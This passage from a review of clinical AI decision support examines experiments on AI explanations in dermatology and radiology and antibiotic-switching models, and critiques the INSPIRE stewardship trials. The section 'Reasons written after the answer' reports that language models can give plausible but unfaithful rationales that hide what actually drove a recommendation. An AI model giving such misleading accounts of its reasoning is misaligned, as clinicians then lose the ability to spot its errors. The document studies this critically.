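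Greater compliance can still raise average accuracy if the AI is usually right. Over all 12 images, lay participants' accuracy rose by 7.7 points with written explanations and 4.8 points with the prediction alone. The figures in the table imply that written explanations would no longer improve on the prediction alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time. Average accuracy also counts a missed melanoma and a false alarm as equally bad, and most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles.

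The written explanations seldom invented features. In one case the AI wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, with the explanation that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, and this mole did look somewhat irregular. A reader would have to know how irregular a harmless mole can be to see that the argument was weak.

### Why physicians reacted differently

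The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three diagnoses after seeing a photograph of one of 34 skin conditions, without any patient history. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI and about 33% with it. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed in any format. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice.

That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because physicians who diagnosed one image in nine correctly had very little accuracy to lose. Replacing their own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis was plainly over-reliance, but it didn't lower their score. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more informative, since the students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

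Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 points from the prediction with a written explanation. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT article, that clinicians did best with no explanation. But the difference was not significant (p = 0.27), and each format had only about 38 physicians, so the ranking may be due to chance.

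Written explanations seemed to improve the match between physicians' confidence and their accuracy. The correlation was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations. Some of this increase may have come from the better diagnoses, because confidence can't track accuracy closely when nearly every answer is wrong. However, the match also did not worsen with written explanations when the AI was wrong, as it did with the other formats. Among lay people, written explanations made confidence match accuracy less well when the AI was wrong.

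In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu argues that the difference arises because experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while novices treat it as part of the evidence. A physician who reads that a rash has a raised border can look for the border and also knows which other diseases produce one. If the text doesn't fit, the physician has a reason to be less confident. A lay reader finds the border and becomes more confident because they have no competing diagnosis in mind. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment recorded people's answers, not how they used the text.

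### Deciding before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also varied the order of events. Half the participants made a diagnosis and then saw the AI's. The other half saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, then reconsidered their own answer with the AI's hidden.

Whether participants saw the AI's answer before or after making their own decision made no significant difference to final accuracy, for lay people or physicians. The case for deciding first relies instead on a count of "deferential" participants, meaning those who were right only on images that the AI also got right. Seeing the AI first raised the share of deferential lay people by an average of 8.4 percentage points, which was not significant. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with written explanations. Each combination of format and order had only about 19 physicians, so that increase amounts to three or four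 people.

The definition of deference is also a problem, because it would include someone who ignored the AI completely but misjudged the same two or three images that it did. Less skilled participants would therefore tend to be classed as deferential whatever they thought of the AI. This may partly explain another finding, that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice.

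Waiting to show doctors the AI's advice could also make it less useful. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy when given before the doctors had formed a hypothesis, but barely helped afterwards. A doctor who has committed to an answer may be harder to mislead but also harder to correct. All the physicians in the simulated sepsis ward prescribed before seeing the AI's dose, so that experiment can't show which effect is larger.

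There is limited evidence that asking clinicians to decide before they see the AI's advice improves their decisions, but it is still a sensible precaution where wrong advice could do serious harm. It also records their initial decision, which is needed to measure how much they rely on the advice.

### Three formats for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues make the strongest case for written explanations. In their 2026 experiment, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from scans and a short description. One group had no AI, and the others saw GPT-4 output in one of three formats: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or a step-by-step explanation of one diagnosis.

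Radiologists who received step-by-step explanations from the AI were 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI, a significant difference. The gains from short answers (5.0 points) and ranked lists (2.5 points) were not significant. The step-by-step group was also 7.2 points more accurate than the short-answer group (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues infer that seeing the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

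Their figures on how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model do not support this very well:

| Format | Diagnosis and reasons right | Diagnosis right, reasons wrong | Diagnosis and reasons wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Ranked list (top item) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step by step | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

When the model was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model about 30% of the time, whether they saw the short answer or the step-by-step explanation, so the explanation did not visibly help them reject errors. They also did not seem to check the steps closely, since they agreed with a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the steps behind it were wrong than when the steps were right.

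The advice also differed in quality. The model was right in 80% of cases when it explained step by step and 75% when it gave a short answer, while the top item of its ranked list was right in 65%. One extra right answer in 20 could account for a good part of the 7.2 points. The advantage of step-by-step explanations remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the model was right. But it was no longer significant among cases where the model's diagnosis and reasons were either right in every format or wrong in every format. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 95.8% with ranked lists and 89.6% with short answers. Spitzer and colleagues rightly point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format could matter most, but those are also the cases where radiologists in different groups received different advice.

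The ranked list looks risky because radiologists' diagnoses so often matched its top item when that item was wrong. The radiologists may have treated the five options as the complete set and stopped looking for others. But the set of cases with wrong advice differed between formats, so the list's errors may simply have been more plausible.

### Reasons written after the answer

Even if physicians checked written reasons carefully, those reasons might have played no part in the AI's decision. In the dermatology experiments, one model classified the photograph and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for the result. GPT-4V could describe the photograph and the textbook signs of melanoma, but its text did not record how the classifier reached its result. Like the corrected explanations of insulin doses, such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful.

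The problem remains when a single language model supplies both the diagnosis and the reasons. These models generate text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the text before it. If the diagnosis comes first, the reasons can't have produced it and are instead generated to fit it. Spitzer and colleagues give an example of their step-by-step format that begins with a diagnosis of cancer spreading from the eye, then lists the findings in its favour. One item is headed "Pathological Confirmation", but the case description includes no tissue results, only the fact that surgeons removed the eye partly to obtain tissue.

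It is better for a model to give its reasons before its answer, because the reasons can then influence the answer, but they may still leave out whatever influenced it most. In the radiology experiment, some correct diagnoses came with wrong reasons, which suggests that the answer did not always depend on the stated steps. Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge research showing that language models' explanations can be unfaithful, and say that such explanations give little help in verifying a model's reasoning.

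Researchers can test a model's rationale by changing one detail of the input and running the model again. Suppose they add a line to a patient's record saying that a previous doctor favoured sertraline, an antidepressant. If the recommendation switches to sertraline but the rationale mentions only the patient's insomnia and weight, the rationale has left out the real cause. A clinician who sees only one recommendation for one patient cannot detect this omission.

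The biased pneumonia model is a useful comparison because its designers knew that it relied on age. The heatmap showed this reliance, though obscurely, and many clinicians still followed the prediction. A language model asked to justify the same prediction might well have cited the patient's cough and fever. Clinicians would probably have found that explanation easier to understand, but it would have hidden the fault completely. An explanation needs to be both faithful and understandable to expose an error, and none of these trials tested a format that was clearly both.

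### What carries over to drug choice

In the trials of respiratory failure, each diagnosis led to one standard treatment, so a clinician who recognised heart failure knew to give a diuretic. Prescribers often lack this advantage. For example, several antidepressants may suit the same patient.

Expertise probably protects clinicians less in drug choice than it protected physicians in the dermatology experiments. Checking an explanation against medical knowledge works when that knowledge rules out the wrong answer. But a language model can give a true and sensible reason for almost any common antidepressant, such as that it helps with sleep, avoids weight gain, or has few interactions. The clinician may confirm every statement and still not know whether the drug is a good choice for this patient. Written explanations may therefore be more persuasive for drug choice than for diagnosis, and less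 useful for finding errors. The same concern applies to language models that recommend antibiotics.

Explanations should help more when the error is about a fact the clinician can look up. If an explanation includes the false claim that the patient has no penicillin allergy, the clinician can catch the error by checking the chart, regardless of how the model reached its recommendation.

The finding about ranked lists is also relevant because prescribing tools often rank several drugs. The antidepressant experiment used a ranked list in every condition with advice, so it could not show whether the list itself made the top drug more attractive.

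Clinicians also learn less from experience in drug choice, since a patient's recovery seldom shows whether another drug would have worked better. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a 2026 paper, reports an experiment in which an AI wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to an effective drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and judged the drug to be more effective in them. Their attitudes to AI and views of its reliability made no difference. Treating the labelled patients more often would have produced more recoveries after treatment in that group, so the physicians' prescribing may have seemed to confirm the AI's mistake.

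## Switching from intravenous to oral antibiotics

Hospital doctors often give the first antibiotics through a drip, because intravenous drugs reach the blood quickly and the cause of the illness may still be unclear. Within a few days, many patients could take tablets instead. Switching promptly is one aim of antibiotic stewardship, the organised effort to treat infection well while limiting unnecessary or overly broad antibiotic use. Doctors usually err by switching too late, so it matters whether AI advice makes them more or less cautious.

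### Why patients stay on a drip

Each extra day with an intravenous line increases the risk of a bloodstream infection, takes up nurses' time and may keep the patient in hospital. Tablets are often just as effective, even for some infections of the blood, heart valves and bones that doctors used to treat only by drip. In the US records used in *Personalising intravenous to oral antibiotic switch decision making* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2024), 70% of patients also moved to drugs that act on a narrower range of bacteria when they switched. *Development of National Antimicrobial Intravenous-to-Oral Switch Criteria and Decision Aid* (Harvey, Hand and colleagues, 2023) estimates that shortening the average intravenous course in England by one day could prevent up to 2,500 bloodstream infections a year and free 1.7 million hours of nursing time.

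Harvey and colleagues consulted 279 people, mostly health professionals, to agree on when a switch is safe. The UK Health Security Agency publishes the resulting 24 criteria as *National antimicrobial intravenous-to-oral switch (IVOS) criteria for prompt switch for adults*. Staff should consider a switch within 48 hours of the first dose and daily after that. The patient's symptoms should be improving, their temperature should have stayed between 36 and 38°C for 24 hours, and their early warning score, which combines vital signs such as heart rate and blood pressure, should be falling. The results of two blood tests for inflammation should also be improving, although staff may still consider a switch if the patient meets all the other criteria. The patient must also be able to swallow and absorb a suitable drug. Infections such as meningitis need special consideration but do not automatically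 rule out a switch.

In England, 19% of patients stay on intravenous antibiotics despite meeting the criteria for switching to oral ones, according to official figures cited in *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* (Ross, Swanepoel and colleagues, 2026). An audit for 2024–25, summarised on Researchclopedia, found a similar 18% among 9,595 cases. Only 33 of 135 hospital trusts took part, and trusts that volunteer may well be better at switching than the rest. Some of these patients may not have been overtreated, because the criteria are an expert consensus, and Harvey and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested this set for safety or effectiveness.

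Of 242 respondents asked about barriers to switching, 40% named lack of time to review patients, 39% named lack of agreement from a senior colleague, and 26% named lack of a decision support tool. Software could plausibly save time, but it is less clear that software would persuade a reluctant senior colleague.

### How the Imperial College model works

Bolton and colleagues, mostly at Imperial College London, built a neural network that estimates each day whether a patient could switch to oral antibiotics. They used 8,694 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital and tested the approach again on 1,668 stays from other US hospitals. All the patients had received both intravenous and oral antibiotics in intensive care.

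The records didn't show when doctors had considered a switch, or why. The researchers therefore labelled every day on intravenous antibiotics "don't switch" and every day on oral antibiotics alone "switch". The model learned to predict what doctors had done, which was not necessarily what would have been best for the patient.

The model uses ten routine measurements, including heart rate, temperature, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and level of consciousness. Software turned these into 960 summaries of each measurement over the day and the whole stay, then searched for the most useful ones. One version of the model uses 37 of these summaries and a simpler one uses five. The five include a measure of how predictable the patient's blood pressure has been. This makes some medical sense, since doctors wait for vital signs to settle, but no doctor calculates it at the bedside. Neither version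 takes into account what infection the patient has or whether they can absorb tablets. Bolton and colleagues suggest adding fixed rules for such cases, and until then a clinician has to consider these factors.

The model produces a score between 0 and 1. Two cutoffs turn it into a traffic light: don't switch, potentially switch, or switch. For the larger version, the published error rates imply the following:

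| In the records, the patient was on | Don't switch | Potentially switch | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intravenous antibiotics | 75% of days | 15% | 10% |
| Oral antibiotics only | 15% of days | 24% | 61% |

Bolton and colleagues report a main result of 0.80 for AUROC, which is normally the probability that a model scores a random "switch" day above a random "don't switch" day, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The usual AUROC does not depend on a cutoff, but they report a different one for each cutoff. Their 0.80 equals the average of two rates at the lower cutoff, where the model correctly classified 85% of oral days and 75% of intravenous days. The usual AUROC would probably be somewhat higher. A simple rule using temperature and early warning score reached 0.66, and the model's figure fell to 0.72 at the other hospitals.

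Even a perfect score would show only that the model agreed with past doctors, and disagreement is hard to interpret. At the lower cutoff, the larger model indicated that 51% of patients could have switched earlier than they did. Some of those patients probably switched later than they needed to, while others may have stayed on intravenous treatment for a good reason that was missing from the model's data.

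The fairness checks have the same weakness, because they also treat past prescribing as correct. Bolton and colleagues tested for "equalised odds", meaning that the model recognises switch days, and raises false alarms, at similar rates across groups, here defined by sex, age, race, insurance, language and marital status. The larger version failed only for patients aged around 30. The smaller one failed for patients aged around 90, Native Americans and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, although the test data included only about 11 Native American patients. Adjusting the cutoffs to help the oldest patients raised the false alarm rate among those around 20 from 29% to 61%. These checks are useful, but if doctors had needlessly kept one group on drips for longer, a model that copied the delay could still pass.

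Clinicians who want more detail than the traffic light gives can open an explanation. It describes the current patient as a mixture of similar past patients and shows how much each one counts, which measurements mattered, and whether the model's output for those patients matched the doctor's decision. Of the explanations shown to physicians in the simulated sepsis ward, they least liked one based on past patients.

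### Forty-two clinicians and 12 patients

*The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing* (Bolton, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of the system with 42 clinicians from 23 UK hospitals. Twenty-six were consultants, and 14 specialised in infectious diseases. Each clinician was interviewed, decided whether 12 fictional or anonymised patients on intravenous antibiotics could switch to oral ones, and filled in questionnaires about the software.

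The researchers divided the clinicians into two groups. For each patient, one group saw standard information and the other also saw the system's advice. *AI Support Shifts Antibiotic Switching Decisions*, a trade-press summary, reports that the standard information included a national decision aid and that the advice included recommendations from both the AI and guideline-based software. The experiment therefore measured the effect of both recommendations together and can't show how much of it was due to the AI.

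For most patients, the two groups made similar decisions and took about the same time, averaging 148.5 seconds per case. Where they differed, the advice made clinicians less likely to switch (odds ratio 0.13, 95% interval 0.03 to 0.50). If 60% of clinicians would switch a patient without advice, an odds ratio of 0.13 means that about 16% would do so with it, and the interval gives a range of 4% to 43%.

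The odds ratio probably overstates the average effect by a lot. According to the trade-press summary, advice reduced the odds of switching across all 504 decisions, but the clearest change came from one patient. Most clinicians switched that patient without advice, and most did not with it. The interval of 0.03 to 0.50 is about what 42 decisions on a single patient would produce, while 504 decisions would normally give a much narrower one. The odds ratio may therefore mainly describe that one case.

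### Advice that makes caution easier

In the case with the clearest change, both the AI and the guideline software advised against switching, and the doctors in the original record had not switched either. Judged against those doctors' choice, the advice improved decisions. But if they had waited too long to switch, a needless delay would count as a success.

The direction of the effect is worrying for stewardship. A doctor may be blamed if a patient gets worse after an early switch, but is seldom criticised for one extra day on a drip. Advice to wait reinforces what already felt safer, while following advice to switch means taking a risk and perhaps arguing with a senior colleague. Clinicians described a culture of caution in the interviews. The review *Barriers to Antimicrobial Prescribing Changes* lists the belief that intravenous drugs are superior among the myths that delay switching.

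If clinicians followed only the advice to wait, even a fairly accurate system could lengthen treatment. In the test records, the larger model would have advised against switching on 15% of the days when patients were already on oral antibiotics. Clinicians who followed that advice but ignored every suggestion to switch would delay the switch for some patients without bringing it forward for any. The experiment doesn't show that this would happen on a ward, since one case seems to account for much of the effect. Still, an average acceptance rate would be a poor measure of this system, because hospitals would need to know separately how often clinicians follow advice to wait and advice to switch.

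Simpler software avoids the problem by only ever recommending a switch to oral drugs. Stanford Medicine's *Reducing IV Use* (2025) describes an electronic alert that encouraged clinicians to make this switch and reduced both intravenous use and costs. *The effectiveness of intravenous (IV) to oral (PO) antibiotic switch (IVOS) interventions*, a systematic review, covers a US system that prompted doctors whenever they prescribed certain intravenous drugs with an oral alternative. Average intravenous use fell by 11.1%. These results are not directly comparable with a vignette study, and Ross and colleagues point out that hospitals usually introduce such prompts together with training and new policies. But a prompt that appears only when a patient might be ready can't reassure a doctor who would rather wait. It also can't warn a doctor who is about to switch too early, though this matters less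 if late switching is the more common mistake.

### Did clinicians ignore wrong advice?

Bolton and colleagues report that clinicians could identify and ignore the deliberately wrong AI advice included in some of the 12 cases. *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing*, an account by CAMO-Net, the research network that ran the study, goes further and says the finding "challenges concerns that AI might lead to over-reliance or automation bias".

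Finding no clear difference in a case with wrong advice is weak evidence that the advice did no harm, because the study is small. Only about 21 clinicians saw each patient with advice and 21 without it. If 10 of 21 switched a patient without advice and 16 of 21 did so with wrong advice, more than a quarter of the group would have changed their decision, but the difference would still fall just short of statistical significance.

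The participants were also likely to be good at spotting errors. The researchers recruited them through personal networks and the email list of the British Infection Association, and a third specialised in infectious diseases. CAMO-Net suggests the system could support non-specialist prescribers, but they are the most likely to miss its mistakes. In the dermatology experiments, for example, medical students relied on AI more than physicians did, whether it was right or wrong.

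The vignettes also did not resemble a night shift, because clinicians had one patient to think about, all the relevant data in front of them and a national decision aid to consult. The guideline software may also have helped, because if it gave the right answer when the AI was wrong, the correction was already on the screen. A hospital could copy that arrangement as a possible safeguard, but it would not show that clinicians can catch the AI's errors unaided.

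Half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions. The trade-press summary treats this as a mismatch with the measured effect and suggests that advice can influence clinicians without their noticing. This is possible, but if the advice mattered mainly in one case, and changed the decisions of only some of the clinicians who saw it there, many participants could have correctly reported that it had not affected them.

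These clinicians do not appear to have followed the AI blindly, at least in cases simple enough to present on a web page.

### Why clinicians opened so few explanations

Clinicians opened the AI's explanation in only 9% of the cases where one was available. They still gave the software a good usability score, 72.3 out of 100, and rated its usefulness at 3.6 out of 5. Bolton and colleagues conclude that explanations are likely to play only a minor role at the point of care.

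Just over half of the participants, roughly 22 people, opened an AI explanation at least once. If each clinician had advice for six of the 12 patients, there were 252 opportunities to open an explanation, and clinicians did so in 9% of them, or about 23 times. So almost everyone who opened an explanation probably did so only once.

Poor quality is probably not the only reason clinicians seldom opened the AI's explanations. They may have tried one out of curiosity, found a list of similar American patients, and decided that it did not help. But they opened the guideline software's explanations even less often, and those presumably referred to criteria they already knew.

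Time is another possible reason. When clinicians opened explanations, they spent about a quarter of their time on the case reading them, which would be nearly 40 seconds for an average case. That is a lot on a ward round with 20 patients. It matters less in an experiment, where no patients are waiting, although busy participants may still want to finish.

Or clinicians may want an explanation only when they disagree with the advice. In the interviews, many said they felt reassured when the system agreed with them and tended to investigate further when it didn't. A low overall rate would then be sensible, because clinicians don't need a reason for something they were going to do anyway. But this can fully explain the 9% only if disagreement was rare. If clinicians disagreed with a quarter of the recommendations and opened explanations only in those cases, they still did so for only about a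 third of their disagreements.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by recording each clinician's decision before the advice appears, then comparing how often clinicians open explanations when they agree with the advice and when they disagree. They could also show the explanation automatically to a random half of participants, to test whether it helps people who would not have opened it. Until someone does this, the 9% figure is weak evidence about whether reading an explanation improves a decision. But clinicians decided about ten cases in eleven without opening an explanation, so an optional explanation is a poor safeguard.

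### Forecasting vital signs

Ross and colleagues, mostly at University College London (UCL), object to training a model on past switches at all. They argue that if doctors switch too late, a model that imitates them will learn the delay. They also found errors in how the Imperial researchers identified switches. Intravenous antibiotics can cause a gut infection called *C. difficile*. Doctors may treat it by stopping the drip and giving a different antibiotic, often vancomycin, by mouth. The Imperial method would label this a successful switch. Vancomycin made up about 13% of the oral antibiotics in the Boston data, so such mistakes may not be rare.

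The first objection is a little too strong, because the Imperial model did suggest earlier switches for many patients. A model that learns the average doctor's behaviour can still help the slowest doctors switch patients sooner, but it can't be used to judge whether the average doctor switches too late.

The UCL model predicts the patient's condition instead of the doctor's decision. Each morning at nine, it takes the previous 48 hours of heart rate, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, blood pressure and temperature. It forecasts all five for the next 12 hours, giving a range of likely values for each. The software splits the 12 hours into four blocks and calculates the probability that each vital sign will be in its normal range in each block. It then multiplies the 20 probabilities together:

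P(stable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₂₀

If all 20 forecasts are 0.97, the score is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54. A patient can therefore get a middling score even when each forecast looks reassuring. The software ranks patients by this score, and clinicians review those at the top to check whether a suitable tablet exists and whether the infection allows a switch.

Ross and colleagues tested the method on past records from intensive care in Boston and from a London hospital group. In London, of the five patients ranked highest each day, 88% went on to meet the criteria for stability, compared with 40% of all patients considered. In Boston, the figures were 40% and 12%. These results depend on where the researchers set the normal ranges. With looser limits, the share of days in Boston that counted as stable rose from 12% to 50%.

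Two models that predicted stability directly, without forecasting vital signs, ranked patients about as well as the forecasts did, or slightly better. In London, even logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, got 84% of its top five right, though in Boston it did much worse than the forecasts. The reason to forecast vital signs is that clinicians can inspect the forecasts.

A forecast is probably easier to check than a list of influential data or similar patients. "Temperature below 38°C until this evening" is in terms clinicians use every day, and by the evening they can see whether it was right. After a few weeks, they would have some idea of when to trust the forecasts. They can also correct for information the software lacks. If a ventilator is controlling a patient's breathing, a normal breathing rate means little, and staff can remove it from the calculation without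 retraining the model.

The forecast is also part of the calculation, so it can't misdescribe the score as a post-hoc explanation can. But this is true only of the standard version, which consistently underestimated how likely patients were to be stable. Ross and colleagues recommend a tuned version wherever clinicians will read the probability itself. The tuned version adds a separate component that predicts stability directly from the network's internal data, so its score no longer comes from the displayed forecasts. A clinician might see five reassuring forecasts next to a low score and be unable to find out why. This is a serious drawback for a system whose main advantage is that people can inspect it.

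Even a correct forecast doesn't fully settle whether to switch a patient to tablets. The model uses only vital signs, not treatments, so it can't estimate how the switch would affect the patient. The evidence that patients stay stable on tablets has to come from clinical trials.

No clinician has yet used the forecasts in a published study, so nobody knows whether clinicians would examine the forecasts more often than they opened the Imperial explanations. According to Ross and colleagues, nobody has evaluated any machine-learning system for this switch prospectively. CiplaMed's *Prospective Evaluation of A Machine Learning-Based Decision Support System*, a conference digest, describes a prospective test of one such tool in 500 patients, but it reports the accuracy of the predictions, not whether patients stopped intravenous treatment sooner or did well afterwards.

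Presenting the forecasts as a list for review avoids telling anyone to keep a patient on a drip. Assessing one patient against the criteria is already quick, but finding the right patients is hard in a hospital where well over a hundred may be on antibiotics. A list can still cause errors of omission. A patient whose heart rate is always a little fast, for reasons unrelated to the infection, could rank near the bottom every morning, and a busy team working down from the top might never reach them.

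## Choosing an antibiotic under stewardship review

Doctors often start an antibiotic before they know which bacteria are causing the infection, because laboratory cultures can take a couple of days. Until the results arrive, they choose a drug based on the symptoms, the patient's history and the bacteria that are common locally. This is called empiric treatment. A broad-spectrum drug seems safer because it acts on more kinds of bacteria, including some that resist standard drugs. But heavy use of broad-spectrum drugs helps resistant bacteria spread, and those bacteria may infect someone else months later.

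In *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for Pneumonia*, Gohil, Septimus and colleagues cite estimates that about half of US patients admitted with pneumonia receive extended-spectrum antibiotics unnecessarily. These drugs cover *Pseudomonas*, which many standard antibiotics don't treat, or multidrug-resistant bacteria such as MRSA. Unnecessary use can harm patients, since even brief exposure raises their risk of a resistant infection or of *C. difficile*.

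### How a stewardship team works

A stewardship team typically includes a pharmacist and, where the hospital has one, an infection specialist. Under approval before use, the pharmacy releases certain broad drugs only after the team agrees. Under review and feedback, doctors prescribe as they see fit. The team looks at the prescription a day or two later, often with culture results in hand, and suggests changes. Software can enter this process at several points:

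| Where software enters | What it does | Who can overrule whom | Who is likely to notice future resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | Suggests a drug or finds the guideline | The doctor can ignore the software, but the team can refuse a restricted drug | The team, if the drug needs its approval |
| At the order | Proposes a narrower drug when the doctor orders a broad one | The doctor can overrule the software at once, and the team can only follow up later | The doctor, but only if the screen shows it |
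| Choosing patients for review | Ranks or flags existing prescriptions | The team can overrule the ranking, and the doctor can usually reject the team's advice | The team |

A doctor will know within days if a narrow-spectrum antibiotic fails, but nobody can trace a resistant infection next year to one prescription today. The stewardship team sees that harm only as a rising resistance rate in the hospital's laboratory figures. The doctor, who has the final say on most orders, is therefore the least likely to see the harm to future patients. In the sepsis and antidepressant experiments, researchers tested whether clinicians would catch the software's errors, but stewardship software is often meant to correct a habit of the clinicians.

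Expert review is also scarce. *Can we rely on artificial intelligence to guide antimicrobial therapy?* (AlGain, Marra and colleagues, 2025) cites official figures showing that fewer than half of US stewardship programmes have a physician leader trained in infectious diseases. This scarcity is the main argument for letting software choose which patients the team reviews. The review *Artificial intelligence for improving decision-making in bacterial infection management* lists a 2016 prospective study of software that flags inappropriate prescriptions, so the idea is not new. However, a patient the software fails to flag may get no second opinion.

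### How the INSPIRE prompts work

The best evidence on software at the point of ordering comes from the INSPIRE trials, run at HCA Healthcare, the largest private community hospital system in the US. For pneumonia and urinary infection, researchers randomly assigned 29 hospitals to use the prompts and 30 to continue with routine stewardship. In a prompt hospital, an order for pneumonia went through these steps:

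1. A doctor orders an extended-spectrum antibiotic for a patient outside intensive care, within 72 hours of admission. The ordering system requires a reason for every antibiotic, so the software knows that the drug is for pneumonia.
2. The software looks up the patient's estimated risk of having the bacteria that the drug is meant to cover. For vancomycin this is MRSA, and for cefepime it is *Pseudomonas*.
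3. If the risk is below 10%, a prompt recommends a standard-spectrum antibiotic. One click replaces the order with ceftriaxone.
4. The doctor accepts the change or continues with the original order.

The risk estimates come from recursive partitioning, a method that builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting past patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. The developers used records from 199,903 pneumonia patients and assessed more than 50 variables, including earlier resistant infections, recent antibiotics, and how often each hospital finds resistant bacteria in its pneumonia patients.

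Gohil's *Stewardship Prompts to Improve Antibiotic Selection for UTI* reports the results for urinary infection. The main measure in both trials was days of extended-spectrum treatment during the first three days in hospital. Two such drugs given to a patient on the same day counted as two days of treatment.

| | Pneumonia | Urinary infection |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment days per 1,000 patient-days, prompt hospitals | 613.9 before, 428.5 during | 392.2 before, 326.0 during |
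| Treatment days per 1,000 patient-days, routine hospitals | 633.0 before, 615.2 during | 431.1 before, 446.0 during |
| Reduction compared with routine stewardship (95% interval) | 28.4% (22.2–34.1%) | 17.4% (11.2–23.2%) |
| Patients switched to a standard drug after a prompt | 12.5% (591 of 4,718) | 10.3% (267 of 2,592) |

Two later trials covered skin and abdominal infections at 92 hospitals, according to *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection*, a 2026 analysis of all four trials. Use of extended-spectrum antibiotics fell by 28% for skin infections and 35% for abdominal infections, as CIDRAP's *Benefits from computerized antibiotic stewardship prompt continue through hospital stay, study finds* reports.

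Narrower treatment caused no clear harm to patients. In the pneumonia trial, 6.7% of patients in hospitals that used the prompts were transferred to intensive care, compared with 6.9% in the other hospitals, and length of stay did not differ significantly. The trial can't rule out moderate harm, because its 95% interval extends to a transfer rate about a fifth higher. The main analysis also excluded patients transferred within two days of admission, and the first drug may have failed in some of them. Adding back those transferred after the first day barely changed the results. Neither trial measured whether resistance later fell.

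### Why rejected prompts may still have worked

Doctors in prompt hospitals chose an extended-spectrum drug first for 26.1% of pneumonia patients, compared with 35.5% in routine hospitals, a gap of 9.4 percentage points. Doctors kept the broad drug for seven in eight of the pneumonia patients for whom they saw a prompt, and accepted prompts changed treatment for just 2.6% of all pneumonia patients in those hospitals. Most of the reduction therefore seems to have come from orders that never triggered a prompt, so the acceptance rate probably understates the system's effect.

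The pattern was similar in the urinary trial, where these drugs made up 13.3% of first choices in the prompt hospitals and 18.8% in the comparison hospitals. However, the prompt hospitals already used these drugs less before the trial, which accounts for part of the gap.

Doctors may have learned from earlier prompts that resistant infections were rarer than they had thought. Or they may have learned it elsewhere, because the prompts came as part of a larger package:

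- Staff learned how the software calculated risk and how often their own hospital found resistant bacteria.
- Investigators held coaching calls every month, compared with every quarter in routine hospitals.
- Local teams received reports on prescribing and on responses to prompts, down to the individual clinician.

Gohil and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these effects. They think the prompt played a prominent part because prescribing changed within three months, and education and feedback usually take longer. This is plausible, but a doctor who knows that a colleague will receive a report on their prescriptions might also change quickly.

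There is no sign that doctors avoided the prompt by recording a different reason for the antibiotic. Pneumonia was the recorded reason for 80.0% of pneumonia patients in prompt hospitals and 80.4% in routine ones.

### A risk figure as a reason

The prompt estimates the chance that this patient has the resistant bacteria the doctor is worried about, without explaining how the model works. If the estimate is right, it is a medical reason to choose the narrower drug, unlike a list of the patient data that influenced the model.

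Doctors and hospitals can also check the figure. A doctor can compare it with what they know about the patient, which is useful because the model had data only from HCA's hospitals and would miss a resistant infection treated elsewhere. The hospital can count how many low-risk patients turn out to have resistant bacteria. In the pneumonia trial, the software classified more than 96% of patients as low risk, and fewer than 2% of these later had a culture that grew resistant bacteria. For urinary infection, it classified more than 94% as low risk, and fewer than 6% of these later had such a culture.

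One patient's culture can't show that a 5% estimate was wrong, so a doctor would need many cases to judge the model. Cultures are also an imperfect check, because about one pneumonia patient in seven had no culture, and bacteria in a sample may be living harmlessly in the patient rather than causing the illness.

With so many low-risk patients, it is unclear how much the model itself contributes. A fixed message that resistant bacteria are rare in pneumonia would have been appropriate for nearly all the same patients. The personal estimate might still persuade doctors who think their patient is an exception, and it keeps the prompt from appearing for the few patients at high risk. But INSPIRE had no comparison group that saw the recommendation without the risk figure, so the trials can't show that the figure made the advice more convincing.

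A doctor can also accept the estimate but reject the recommendation, because the 10% threshold reflects an expert panel's judgement about how much risk to one patient is acceptable to reduce later resistance. Gohil and colleagues suggest that the recorded estimate also reassured doctors about legal liability. If so, it influenced them partly through that reassurance, which an inaccurate estimate would provide equally well.

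### Putting the trade-off into a formula

Software can also state this judgement openly. Howard, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic antibiotic decision-making in urinary tract infection*, describe an algorithm from Liverpool that gives each of 13 antibiotics a score, called its utility, and recommends the highest:

U = p × (O + C + S)

- p is the predicted probability that the drug would act against the patient's bacteria.
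- O rewards drugs that are unlikely to cause toxicity or *C. difficile* infection.
- C rewards fixed features of the drug, such as being specific to urinary infections or available as a tablet.
- S rewards drugs that staff can give intravenously, and grows exponentially with the severity of the illness.

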